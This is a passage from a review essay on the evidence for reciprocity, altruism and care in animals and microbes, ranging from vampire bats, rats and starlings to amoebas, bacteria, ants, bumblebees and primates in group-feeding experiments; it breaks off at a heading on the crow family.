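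Established partners are hard to test in this way, because one missed meal may matter little after years of sharing. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) therefore watched new relationships form. They caught 27 adult females at two sites far apart in Panama and housed strangers together, first in pairs or groups of four and later in one large group. They also included 13 younger bats born in captivity. Over 15 months and 638 fasting trials, new grooming relationships formed in 52% of the possible pairs, but new food-sharing relationships formed in only 11%.

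Grooming usually came before blood sharing. A bat that later received blood from another groomed that bat more and more often until the first donation, and the rate then levelled off. In pairs that never shared blood, the grooming rate stayed low. Biologists call this pattern "raising the stakes", because an animal risks a little on a new partner and then more if the partner responds well. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with 4.6 expected by chance.

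The bats also made new friends more slowly when old ones were available. Pairs of strangers that came to share food took an average of 18 days to make their first donation in the small cages, where at least one of the two had no familiar companion, and 232 days in the large group. If the bats had simply fed others that resembled them, they should have found suitable partners sooner in the large group. Carter and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far for raising the stakes, but the researchers did not prevent any bat from repaying.

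Researchers also investigated why a bat with relatives in the roost would feed non-relatives. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, they fasted or removed a hungry female's usual donors so that none could feed her. Females with more ties to unrelated roostmates then received more food, according to *Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019). Unrelated friends seem to serve as insurance for bats, which would explain why selection favours these friendships even though kin usually provide the food.

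### Rats and monkeys

Experiments with rats come closer to the missing test because researchers can decide which partners help. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (Rutte and Taborsky, 2007), a rat could pull a stick to bring an oat flake within its neighbour's reach, but got nothing itself. Each of 19 females spent five days with partners that pulled for her and another five with partners that did not, and received the same number of flakes either way. When she then met a stranger she could help, she pulled 0.86 times a minute after receiving help and 0.71 times after receiving none, a difference of 21%.

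Rutte and Taborsky call this generalised reciprocity, in which an animal helps anyone if someone has helped it. It differs from the direct reciprocity that Trivers described because the strangers had done nothing for these rats. Rutte and Taborsky tested direct reciprocity in a follow-up, and report that a rat was 50.7% more likely to help a partner that had helped her than to help a stranger after other rats had helped her.

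Past help had a modest effect, however. Rats pulled 0.29 times a minute when alone, so having a neighbour raised the rate far more than past help did. The rats had also spent eight weeks learning to take turns with a littermate, with 35 sessions in each role. Rats can evidently adjust their help to the help they receive, but this training makes it hard to say how often they do so in the wild. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* answers such criticism by pointing out that rats also reciprocate grooming, which needs no training.

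Rats seem to have enough memory for reciprocity. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021) let each rat meet four partners, some helpful and some not, on four successive days. On the fifth day, the rat could feed one of them. Rats closely matched the amount of help this partner had given. Schweinfurth and Call had concluded two years earlier that rats do not match amounts, so it is unclear how exact their memory for favours is. *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* reports that past help also influences whom rats recruit for a joint task, but kinship does not.

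Rats reciprocate without forming close friendships, as far as researchers can tell, even after sharing a cage for more than a year and a half. Schweinfurth and Call think a rat's last encounter with a partner leaves it with a good or bad attitude towards that partner, which it acts on when they next meet.

Grooming among monkeys and apes is the most familiar candidate for reciprocity. Tests of whether they trade it have had mixed results, and many grooming partners are relatives. Changes in grooming over time can also be ambiguous. After one chimpanzee group's alpha male died, the remaining males groomed each other more and more. Each may have been grooming more in response to the grooming he received, but Carter and colleagues point out that the males may also have become less wary of attack from anyone in the group.

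Experiments with brown capuchin monkeys suggest that friendship can matter more than recent favours. A capuchin that receives food from a neighbour will often later let that neighbour have some of its own food. But when capuchins had a choice, they were more likely to share with a close companion than with a monkey that had just fed them. Schweinfurth and Call report that the same monkeys repaid recent favours when tested in pairs, and reciprocated over the longer term in groups of three.

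### Superb starlings

The most thorough field evidence comes from superb starlings in Kenya. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) analysed records of nine groups over 20 years, or 40 breeding seasons, in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*. Observers recorded 12,112 visits to 410 nests and 563 birds helping to feed chicks or guard nests that were not their own. Most members of a group are not close relatives, and average relatedness within a group is only 0.08.

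The starlings often returned to helping after they had bred. Of 329 birds with complete life records, 241 changed roles more than once, so a bird that had helped at a neighbour's nest might later have that neighbour as a helper. Biologists had generally assumed that such helpers could not get the same help back. In most birds of this kind, young adults help first and may breed later, but seldom return to helping.

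The starlings favoured kin. An increase of 0.19 in relatedness raised the rate of helping by 76%. However, most of the helping the team observed was by birds unrelated to either parent. Even on days when birds could have helped kin, they had an average chance of 39% of helping at a nest of non-kin. They also favoured particular non-relatives, which they would have no reason to do if they were helping only to enlarge the group.

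The team saw birds help each other in 142 of the 528 pairs in which it could have observed help in both directions. On average, it saw the second bird return the help 272 days after seeing the first bird give it. About half of these pairs were of the same sex, so the birds were not all helping to win a mate.

To separate reciprocity from kinship, the researchers used a statistical model that included each pair's relatedness and whether help had ever gone the other way. Birds in reciprocating pairs helped at a rate 242% higher than others before the researchers allowed for relatedness, and still 169% higher afterwards. If a helper in a one-way pair spent 10 minutes at the nest, an equally related helper in a reciprocating pair would be expected to spend about 27.

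The model counted a bird as failing to help only if it was in the group that season, so living in the same group could not produce the result alone. A separate analysis gave the same result by comparing the records with random reshuffles of helping among the birds that could have helped at each nest on each day. Help from a particular partner also predicted a bird's helping better than the total help it received did, so the starlings were not just repaying the group as a whole.

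The pattern was clear only among birds that had joined from other groups. Females that stayed in their birth group never bred there, so other birds could not return the same kind of help. Among males that stayed, the researchers could not separate reciprocity from kinship.

Even this evidence doesn't show that starlings help because they were helped. The model counted a pair as reciprocating if each bird ever helped the other, in either order, so two birds that got on well for some other reason would look the same. Earl and colleagues accept that pseudo-reciprocity is difficult to exclude, and suggest using recorded calls to test for it. Researchers have already done something similar with wild dwarf mongooses, playing recordings that made a particular mongoose seem to be keeping watch more than usual. Its companions groomed it more later that day. This is some of the best evidence that wild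 animals reward help, because the mongooses needed no training and the researchers controlled which animal seemed helpful.

### How rarity can be an illusion

Earl and colleagues also tested how much data they would have needed. Three breeding seasons were enough to detect favouritism towards kin, but it took 27 to detect reciprocity. After ten years, they would have reported that starlings favour kin and found no sign of reciprocity.

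Reciprocity is harder to detect than relatedness, because an observer has to see help in both directions, while a blood sample from each bird is enough to estimate relatedness. Suppose two starlings help each other, and observers have a one-in-five chance of recording the help in each direction. If the chances are independent, observers will record both in only 4% of such pairs (0.2 × 0.2), and another 32% will look as if only one bird helps. The actual starling records were very sparse, because observers saw most pairs of breeders and helpers together on only one day.

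The 20-year starling study weakens the negative findings from shorter studies. White-fronted bee-eaters and bell miners, two other birds that help at nests, sometimes return help within a season, but researchers judged kin selection to be more important. A short study of the starlings would have led to the same conclusion and missed most of the reciprocity. But 20 years of observation would not necessarily reveal reciprocity in every species. If we blamed every negative result on too little data, no observation could show that reciprocity is rare. For a fair test, researchers would estimate beforehand how many seasons they need to detect an effect of a given size, and accept the result if none appears.

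### What counts as reciprocity

Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, found that most reviews considered reciprocity absent or very rare outside humans, although some researchers thought it important and underrated. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Some authors count any pair of animals that help each other about equally. Others require an animal to weigh an immediate gain from cheating against a later gain from cooperating. The verdict on the same animals therefore depends on what we require:

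| Requirement | Vampire bats | Norway rats | Superb starlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help goes both ways within pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animals help a partner because it helped them | Likely, but not directly tested | Yes, in trained rats | Possible, but not tested |
| Animals keep an exact count of favours | No sign of it | Disputed | Not tested |

Some definitions of reciprocity are so strict that nothing may satisfy them. One requires that helping lower the helper's expected reproduction until the help is repaid. Carter and Wilkinson say that nobody has demonstrated such a temporary loss in any supposed case of cooperation. Requiring an exact count of favors is also a poor standard, because humans often don't keep one. Schweinfurth and Call note that people may keep track of favors with strangers and business partners, but rarely with friends.

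Under a very loose definition, reciprocity is widespread, but finding it does not show whether the partners care for each other. Schweinfurth and Call count any exchange in which each side's contribution depends on the other's, which includes plants and root fungi that trade nutrients.

Reciprocity, as defined here, means helping on condition that the partner helps too. The evidence for it is strongest in rats and mongooses, and vampire bats probably qualify as well. Strict turn-taking seems to be rare. Lasting relationships in which help goes both ways are probably more common than the reviews of the 2000s suggested, but researchers have studied too few species for long enough to say how common they are.

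### Good service without affection

Reciprocity can work well between animals that have no apparent reason to care about each other. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat their protective mucus, but doing so harms them. Clients that can reach several cleaners tend to leave one that bites them and visit another. Clients that can reach only one cleaner often chase it when it bites, and it then treats them better. Clients waiting nearby also prefer cleaners they have seen behaving well.

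Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested these responses with plastic plates that held prawn, which the cleaners preferred, and fish flakes. When a cleaner ate prawn, the plate either moved away or chased it, but nothing happened when it ate flakes. After six learning trials, the cleaners ate more of the flakes. Affection is unlikely to explain the change, since the plates stood in for clients. A cleaner only needs to learn which bites lose it a meal or get it chased.

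Feelings may still support reciprocity in other animals, as Trivers thought they do in humans. Schweinfurth and Call think this happens in vampire bats. A bat that becomes attached to companions that treat it well can keep helping them without remembering each favour. Their evidence is that bats' friendships can last more than ten years, that bats share food mostly with their friends, and that the amount of blood and grooming they give is linked to oxytocin. This fits attachment, but nobody has shown that bats want their friends to do well for the friends' own sake.

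### What this means for the broad claim

Many animals meet the same companions every day, so if repeated interaction tended to produce kindness through mutual favours, such favours should be common. If they are rare, that would count against the broad claim that repeated interaction tends to produce kindness. A defender could still argue that kindness arises when individuals choose sincere partners, but that requires more than repeated meetings.

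If reciprocity is common, that supports the broad claim less than it might seem to. Rats reciprocate without apparent friendship, and cleaner fish give good service because clients leave or chase them when they don't. Repeated interaction could therefore produce much fair dealing but little care. Even the relationships that look most like friendship are selective. Vampire bats mostly fed their old companions, and came to feed only a few of the strangers they lived with.

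The two best examples of long-term exchange better fit the narrow claim that dependence matters more than repeated contact. A vampire bat can starve after a few bad nights, and superb starlings need helpers to breed successfully in an unpredictable climate, so both species depend on willing partners. But the sample is biased, because researchers chose to study these animals partly for their conspicuous helping. To show that the claim is true, they would need equally long records of animals that live in stable groups but can manage without each other.

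The experiment that Carter and Wilkinson called for would also help show whether bats care about the partners they feed. If bats stopped feeding a partner that could no longer repay them, they would be reciprocating. If they went on feeding it for months, while still refusing strangers, that would weaken the case for reciprocity and strengthen the case for care.

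## Can animals and microbes cooperate without caring?

The cleaner wrasse serves its clients well without any sign of affection, but it has a brain, so we can't be certain that it feels nothing for them. We can rule out feeling in bacteria and amoebas because they have no nervous system, yet some of them make large sacrifices for their neighbours. Social insects are a harder case because they have brains and some of them nurse their wounded.

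### Amoebas that die for others

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba that eats bacteria. When food runs out, the amoebas gather into a slug, crawl to a new place and form a ball of spores on a thin stalk. About 20% of the cells die to make the stalk, which lifts the others as much as a few millimetres above the soil, according to *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks* (2024). The height helps the spores spread. This is altruism in the biologist's sense, because a stalk cell gives up any chance of reproducing.

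The amoebas that gather may belong to different strains, so a strain can cheat by supplying less than its share of the stalk. Suppose 100 cells of an honest strain join 100 cells of a cheat. The honest strain turns 20 of its cells into stalk and leaves 80 spores, while the cheat makes no stalk and leaves 100 spores, which raises its share from 50% to 56%. But the stalk has only 20 cells, instead of the 40 it would have if both strains were honest. A cheat that cannot make a stalk by itself will do worse as it becomes common, because it will meet mostly its own kind. The 2024 paper suggests that shortened stalks may limit such cheats even when there are honest partners to exploit.

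Cheating also fails when all the cells in a group descend from one cell, because a cheat can then exploit only its own relatives. The cells of a human body cooperate for this reason. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023) reports that amoebas evolving under low relatedness lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. It also notes that multicellular life has evolved more than 20 times, mostly in organisms that grow from a single cell or are otherwise clones.

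Relatedness can affect which strains succeed for reasons other than cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and let them evolve for ten social generations. One strain prevailed in all twelve populations when relatedness was high, while three strains predominated in all twelve when it was low.

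### Bacteria that share iron

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people, needs iron, which is often scarce. It releases molecules called siderophores that bind iron, and neighbouring cells can take up the bound iron. A cell that makes no siderophores can therefore get iron without spending energy on making them.

Griffin, West and Buckling tested in 2004 how relatedness affects this sharing. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* summarises their finding that siderophore production evolves when the strains living together are closely related. *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, describes how producers outcompete cheats when a single clone founds each group, but lose to them when several clones do.

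Suppose, for example, that making siderophores lowers a cell's growth by 1, and that the siderophores raise each cell's growth by 3 times the proportion of producers in its group.

| Group | Growth of a producer | Growth of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| All producers | 2 | – |
| Half producers, half cheats | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All cheats | – | 0 |

In the mixed group, cheats do better. But if one cell founds each group, there are no mixed groups, and producers grow by 2 while cheats don't grow at all. Between these extremes, let *r* be the difference between the average proportion of producers in a producer's group and in a cheat's group. Producers then grow faster when 3*r* > 1, which is Hamilton's rule with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. To meet this condition, bacteria only have to stay close to where they divided, so that most of their neighbours are copies of themselves. They don't have to judge sincerity,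 unlike the people in Robert Frank's argument about choosing partners.

Factors other than relatedness can also protect against cheats. In *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil* (Luján, Gómez and Buckling, 2015), rare cheats could invade a population of producers but not replace it. They did better when the researchers shook the soil in water, which broke up the local clusters. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) found that the arrangement of this bacterium's genes prevents mutants that stop making the main siderophore from exploiting what others make.

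### Why workers give up breeding

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* gives the usual definition: generations overlap, group members care for the young together, and many individuals are temporarily or permanently sterile. Most workers raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. To apply Hamilton's rule to a worker, we compare the brothers and sisters she helps rear with the sons and daughters she gives up, weighting each by relatedness.

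Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual way of determining sex. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of genes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one. A father therefore passes all his genes to every daughter. Two full sisters share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

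A female's relatedness to her own daughter is only ½, so a worker seems to gain more from rearing a sister. Biologists once thought this might explain why sterile workers evolved so often in ants, bees and wasps.

A worker loses much of this advantage when she also rears brothers. A brother has no father, so he shares none of the genes she got from hers. He shares half of those she got from her mother, so her relatedness to him is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. If she rears equal numbers of brothers and sisters, her average relatedness to them is ½, the same as to her own young.

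If workers in every colony reared mostly sisters, males would become scarce and each would have more offspring on average. With three females to every male, a male would have three times as many offspring as a female. A brother would then be worth 3 × ¼ = ¾ to a worker, the same as a sister. Her own sons would rise in value too, from ½ to 1½, so three daughters and one son would also be worth an average of ¾ each. The close relatedness of sisters therefore favours helping only in colonies that rear a larger proportion of females than the population as a whole. Sterile workers can also evolve without this close relatedness, as they have in termites, whose males and females both have two sets of genes.

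The number of males a queen mates with may matter more. If she mates with several, many of her daughters are half-sisters, who share genes only through their mother. The table assumes that workers rear equal numbers of brothers and sisters, and that each of the queen's mates fathers the same number of daughters.

| Queen's mates | Average relatedness to sisters | Average relatedness to all siblings | Siblings a worker must rear for each offspring she gives up |
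|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.82 |

If the queen mates only once, natural selection can favor workers that raise siblings instead of their own young, even if they are only slightly better at it. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma therefore proposed that permanent worker castes evolved only in lineages whose females mated with a single male for life.

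Hughes and colleagues tested this idea in 2008 by reconstructing the family tree of ants, bees and wasps. They found eight separate origins of eusociality, all in ancestors whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that single mating was probably common among the ancestors of these insects, so finding it in all eight cases would not be surprising. One could use the same method to argue that the insects' system of sex determination was essential, since all eight ancestors shared that too.

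Models also give conflicting results. *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011) reports simulations in which multiple mating often let helping spread faster, because a more varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) revisits a different model, in which monogamy had no consistent effect, and concludes that monogamy does promote sterility. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) rejects another rival model because he thinks the situations it describes never occurred in nature.

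*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* presents a model in which workers could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, provided that colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate measured in one species of paper wasp, however, workers could evolve only if queens mated once. Monogamy probably made sterile workers much easier to evolve, but it may not have been necessary.

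### Altruism under enforcement

Workers are not always as selfless as they look. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is ½, to a full sister's son ⅜, to a brother ¼ and to a half-sister's son ⅛. If the queen mated once, a worker does better when her sisters' sons survive than when her brothers do. If the queen mated with *n* males, the average relatedness to another worker's son is

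$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{4n}$$

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls below ¼, which is her relatedness to the queen's sons. She would still gain most from sons of her own, but she would gain more from the queen's sons than from those of other workers. Selection can therefore favour workers that destroy each other's eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that workers removed nearly all the eggs laid by other workers, but far fewer of the queen's.

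Policing reduces what a worker gains by laying eggs, because her nestmates will eat them. In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing was more effective. Much of the workers' restraint may therefore be enforced. This enforcement isn't obvious from a smoothly running hive, so harmony within a group is poor evidence that its members care about each other.

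### Rescue and nursing in ants

Some ants help particular nestmates in ways that look much more like care. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues tied a nylon thread around an ant's waist, fastened the thread to a piece of paper, and buried the paper and part of the ant in sand. Five ants from one colony then had seven minutes with the victim. In all nine tests where the victim was an active nestmate, some of the five dug away sand, pulled the victim's legs and bit the thread.

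No ant attempted a rescue in the other 45 tests, in which the snare held an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket, a nestmate that the researchers had chilled until it stopped moving, or nothing. The ants attacked the foreign ants and the cricket, and ignored the chilled nestmate.

Since only active nestmates got help, the victim probably has to send a signal, most likely a chemical one. The trigger is very simple in some other species. Tropical fire ants dig for buried nestmates mainly in response to the carbon dioxide the buried ants give off, according to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of ant rescue. Nowbahari and colleagues doubt that a chemical call could guide *Cataglyphis* ants to the thread itself, but a simple rule might be enough, such as biting any foreign object close to the source of the call. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* (2024) argues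 that many experiments strongly suggest that rescuers can identify exactly what is holding the victim. Even if they can, they could do so without concern for the victim.

The Matabele ants that carry home their wounded after raiding termites also treat them in the nest. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* reports that the ants can tell when a wound is infected, probably because infection changes the chemicals on the injured ant's surface. They apply antimicrobial substances from a gland, which reduces deaths among infected ants by 90%.

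Termite-hunting ants also appear to practise triage, because they leave the worst casualties behind. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair (2018) found that ants that had lost five limbs received no help. The selection depended on how the victims behaved. Badly injured ants did not respond to the helpers, while lightly injured ants behaved as if their injuries were worse when nestmates were near. The colony benefits from this sorting without any ant having to judge who will survive.

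Florida carpenter ants have lost the gland that produces these substances, and they amputate instead. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024), Frank, Buffat and colleagues cut ants' legs at either the femur (the upper segment) or the tibia (further down) and infected the wounds with bacteria. Nestmates bit off the injured leg at its base in 21 of 24 ants with femur wounds. All 21 survived, and the other three died. Nestmates did not amputate the leg of any of the 24 ants with tibia wounds, but in a separate comparison, they spent twice as long tending tibia wounds as femur wounds.

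The ants' choice of treatment makes medical sense. When the researchers amputated legs an hour after infecting them, they saved ants with femur wounds but not those with tibia wounds. Amputation saved ants with tibia wounds only if the researchers did it immediately, and the ants took at least 40 minutes to amputate a leg. The femur contains most of the muscle that moves blood through the leg, so damage there probably slows the spread of bacteria.

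An ant can choose correctly just by responding to where the wound is, without understanding any of this. The ants amputated legs with sterile femur wounds about as often as infected ones, in 76% and 88% of cases, so they were not responding to infection. Frank and colleagues suggest that most wounds become infected in nature, which would make it a good rule to amputate either way. Another carpenter ant also amputates as a precaution, according to a study described by the University of Würzburg. Help that fits the victim's need is therefore only weak evidence of care if a simple cue normally accompanies that need.

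### Pupae that call for their own destruction

When workers of the invasive garden ant find a pupa with a deadly fungal infection, they pull it out of its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, killing the pupa before the fungus can spread. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pupae trigger this response themselves. They infected some worker pupae and left others uninfected, then kept each pupa alone or with two adult workers. Only infected pupae kept with workers produced more of two waxy chemicals on their surface. Infected pupae activated the measured immune genes with or without workers present, so the chemical change was not just a by-product of the immune response.

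When the researchers coated healthy pupae with extract from these signalling pupae, workers unpacked them more often than pupae coated with a control extract. The difference was only just significant for worker pupae (one-sided *p* = 0.0496) but clearer for queen pupae (*p* = 0.0145). Infected queen pupae did not signal, perhaps because they had less need to. The amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold by the end of the experiment, while in worker pupae it kept rising.

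Hamilton's rule explains the signal well. A sterile worker with a fatal infection has almost no chance of reproducing, and her death protects a nest full of relatives. She gives up her life, but it is hard to believe that a pupa, still turning from a larva into an adult, does so out of concern for others.

### The argument from ants

Rats and ants both pull at a trapped companion's limbs or tail and bite whatever is restraining it. Researchers credited the rats with empathy but explained the ants' behaviour without mentioning shared feelings. In *Pro-sociality without empathy* (2012), Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues used this contrast to argue that rescue alone is not evidence of empathy. In their view, researchers must also show that the helper represents the other's emotional state and acts in order to improve its wellbeing.

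They recommend two kinds of test. One is to make an outcome less valuable and see whether the animal stops working for it. A rat that presses a lever for food, for instance, should press less once that food has made it ill. The other is to change whether the action produces the outcome. The University of Oxford's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'* applies this reasoning to rescue. If a trapped animal became calmer when the helper moved away, a helper that wanted to relieve its distress should move away. The test would also have to rule out the possibility that the helper merely wanted the distress signals to stop.

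Despite the press release's title, the argument doesn't show that rats lack empathy, and Vasconcelos and colleagues claim only that empathy remains unproven outside humans. Similar behaviour can have different causes. A thermostat and a person both turn on the heating when a room gets cold, but this is no reason to think that the person doesn't feel cold. To learn what causes a rescue, we need other evidence. We have some for rodents, such as the finding that prairie voles' stress hormones matched their partners'. Rodents also inherited many of the same brain structures as humans, while insect brains are organised very differently.

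Our belief that ants don't care is also an inference. As we saw, a smell seems to be enough to make Matabele ants carry a nestmate home, but that doesn't prove they lack concern. A recording of a crying baby can bring a parent running to an empty room, and we don't conclude that the parent doesn't love the baby. The ants' behavior when the signal is missing is better evidence. *Cataglyphis* ants did nothing for a trapped nestmate that was too cold to move, whereas a parent who found a child trapped and silent would be even more alarmed. Perhaps the ants took the nestmate for dead. Still, ants respond to the signal even when no nestmate needs help, and fail to help one that is in need but gives no signal, which is what we would expect if they respond only to the signal.

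This inference, if right, is a problem for the narrow claim that kindness arises under pressures such as kinship, care of young and interdependence. Ants face all three in an extreme form, since they live among close relatives, spend much of their lives rearing young and cannot survive for long alone. Yet they seem to help without caring, as the contingency claim predicts for an unrelated lineage. A defender of the narrow claim could reply that care also requires a brain able to follow the changing needs of particular companions. That is plausible, since a fixed response may serve a colony of thousands of similar workers well enough, but it adds a condition that needs its own evidence.

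### Do bumblebees catch each other's moods?

A 2025 study in *Science* makes it harder to assume that insects feel nothing. Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether one bumblebee's mood could affect another's. *Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) describes the experiments. Bees first learned that artificial flowers of one colour, blue or green, held sugar and that flowers of the other colour held only water. The researchers then offered flowers of an intermediate colour. People in a good mood tend to expect better outcomes in ambiguous situations, so a bee that flies to these flowers sooner may be in something like a good mood.

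Bees visited the ambiguous flowers sooner if they had just received an unexpected drop of sugar or had spent 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk sugar. Meeting an unrewarded bee did not have this effect. The effect of meeting a rewarded bee disappeared in the dark, which suggests that smell alone was not enough. It appeared when a long transparent partition separated the bees, but not when the partition was short. The researchers suggest that the long partition forced the bees closer together, but Mendl points out that they could check this by measuring how long the bees spent near each other. Each treatment had 24 bees.

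The sugar might only have made the bees more active, so the researchers had bees choose between two arms of a maze, where moving faster could not make them look more optimistic. Bees that had drunk sugar again made the more optimistic choice. But the contagion results that Mendl describes are based on how quickly bees reached the flowers, so an excited bee may have made its companion more active without improving its mood. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* says that sugar in an earlier experiment may only have increased the bees' motivation to feed. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* offers another explanation that does not involve emotion. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026), researchers have used this kind of test on only three invertebrates: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

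Mendl considers the study the first evidence of affective contagion in an invertebrate, but says that whether bees consciously feel these states is still disputed. Contagion also wouldn't show that bees care about each other, just as it doesn't show this in zebrafish. Ants belong to the same order of insects as bees, so if the result holds up, researchers should test ants for contagion before concluding that they feel nothing for a trapped nestmate. Even if ants do care, helping doesn't require it, since bacteria share iron and have no brain.

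## Which ways of life go with helping others?

If the narrow claim is right, species that share the care of their young should, for example, be more helpful than close relatives that do not. To check this, researchers need to give many species the same test. They cannot pool the experiments described so far, because small changes in the payoffs or apparatus can make the same species look generous or indifferent.

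### The group service test

The primatologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik developed a test in which an animal can feed its group but not itself. *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works with primates. A board stands outside the cage, with a food bowl at one end and a handle at the other, more than two arm's lengths apart. Pulling the handle brings the food within reach, but the board slides back when the animal lets go. To feed a groupmate, an animal has to leave the spot nearest the food, pull the handle and hold it until another animal has taken the food.

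Each animal first learns to use the handle while the food is close enough for it to take. The group then has five test sessions, each with 70 chances to deliver food, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl is empty. If a group keeps delivering food, the researchers put a fine mesh in front of the bowl so that pulling no longer feeds anyone. These controls help rule out the possibility that the animals pull only in play or because the food attracts them.

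A group's score is the percentage of food it delivers in the last two test sessions, counting only deliveries by individuals that pulled significantly more in the test than in the control. The score measures what the researchers call proactive prosociality, meaning help that nobody has asked for. This differs from kindness, since the groupmates are neither hungry nor in distress.

### Fifteen primate species

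Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 species: two lemurs, nine monkeys and four apes, including humans (kindergarten children). In one session, a family of golden-headed lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered 98.6% of the food. The lion-tailed macaques and the ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two sessions.

The best predictor of a species' score was how much allomaternal care its young receive. The researchers compared predictors using a measure called AICc, which is lower when a statistical model fits the data well without being too complicated. If two models differ by Δ points, the data support the better one more strongly by a factor of

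$$e^{\Delta/2}$$

Among the nonhuman species, the next-best predictor was whether a species forms lasting pairs, which was 16 points worse than allomaternal care, a factor of about 3,000. Social tolerance, measured by how evenly a group shared access to food, was 18.4 points worse. Brain size was 19.9 points worse, and species with larger brains tended to give less. The children's score was close to what the other primates' results would predict for a species with as much shared childcare as humans have.

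These results support the cooperative breeding hypothesis. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik write that "cooperative breeding is accompanied by psychological changes leading to greater prosociality". Where several adults feed the young, a good helper looks for chances to provide food instead of waiting for the young to beg. On this hypothesis, the same inclination came to benefit other members of the group. Human ancestors may have started sharing childcare when they moved into savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. The other great apes never started sharing childcare, which would explain why our closest relatives are less generous in this test than some small monkeys.

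However, the evidence is weaker than a factor of 3,000 suggests. Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. These monkeys share other traits, such as small bodies and frequent twins, any of which might have made them generous. The researchers adjusted for shared ancestry, but no adjustment can turn one family into several independent cases. They also tested only one group each for 11 of the 15 species.

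The researchers did rule out some alternatives by looking at who fed whom. If pair bonds were the cause, mates should mostly feed each other, but marmoset mates fed each other less than expected by chance. Lion tamarin mates favoured each other, but when the researchers removed the breeding female, the rest of the family still delivered 90% of the food.

### What marmosets are trying to do

Burkart and van Schaik (2020), in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, tested whether marmosets pull a handle in order to feed others. They divided a family's cage so that pulling the handle delivered food to a separate compartment, which held either half the family or nobody. The marmosets pulled in 56% of trials when the compartment was occupied and in 16% when it was empty. Excitement at having company cannot explain the difference, because the area around the handle was more crowded when the other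 compartment was empty.

In 79% of 231 timed deliveries in another family, the marmoset pulling the handle let go in the same second that its groupmate took the food. The first family pulled less often when the other compartment was empty, even though the food was just as visible. This suggests that the marmosets weren't pulling just because the food attracted them and letting go because it was gone.

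This is good evidence that marmosets intend to deliver food, but not that they care about whoever eats it. A waiter can hold out a plate until a customer takes it without caring about the customer. The way adult marmosets share with their young suggests more strongly that they care. Adults share more when a food is new to a young marmoset or too hard for it to get. In an experiment that Burkart and van Schaik cite, they also shared more when alone with the young than when other adults were present, so they were probably not sharing to impress anyone.

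If shared care makes species more generous, it might also explain why some marmoset families are more generous than others. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, analysed results from 49 marmosets in 11 families. In the wild, male helpers usually improve an infant's chances of survival, while female helpers may start to compete with the breeding female. Consistent with this, families with more adult female helpers delivered less food. Male helpers who had experience of rearing young gave more, but female helpers with such experience did not.

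The main analysis of individuals included only seven male helpers, and the experienced ones were also older. Burkart acknowledges that competition over breeding, rather than care of the young, could explain the pattern. Female helpers might give less because they have more reason to quarrel.

### Eight members of the crow family

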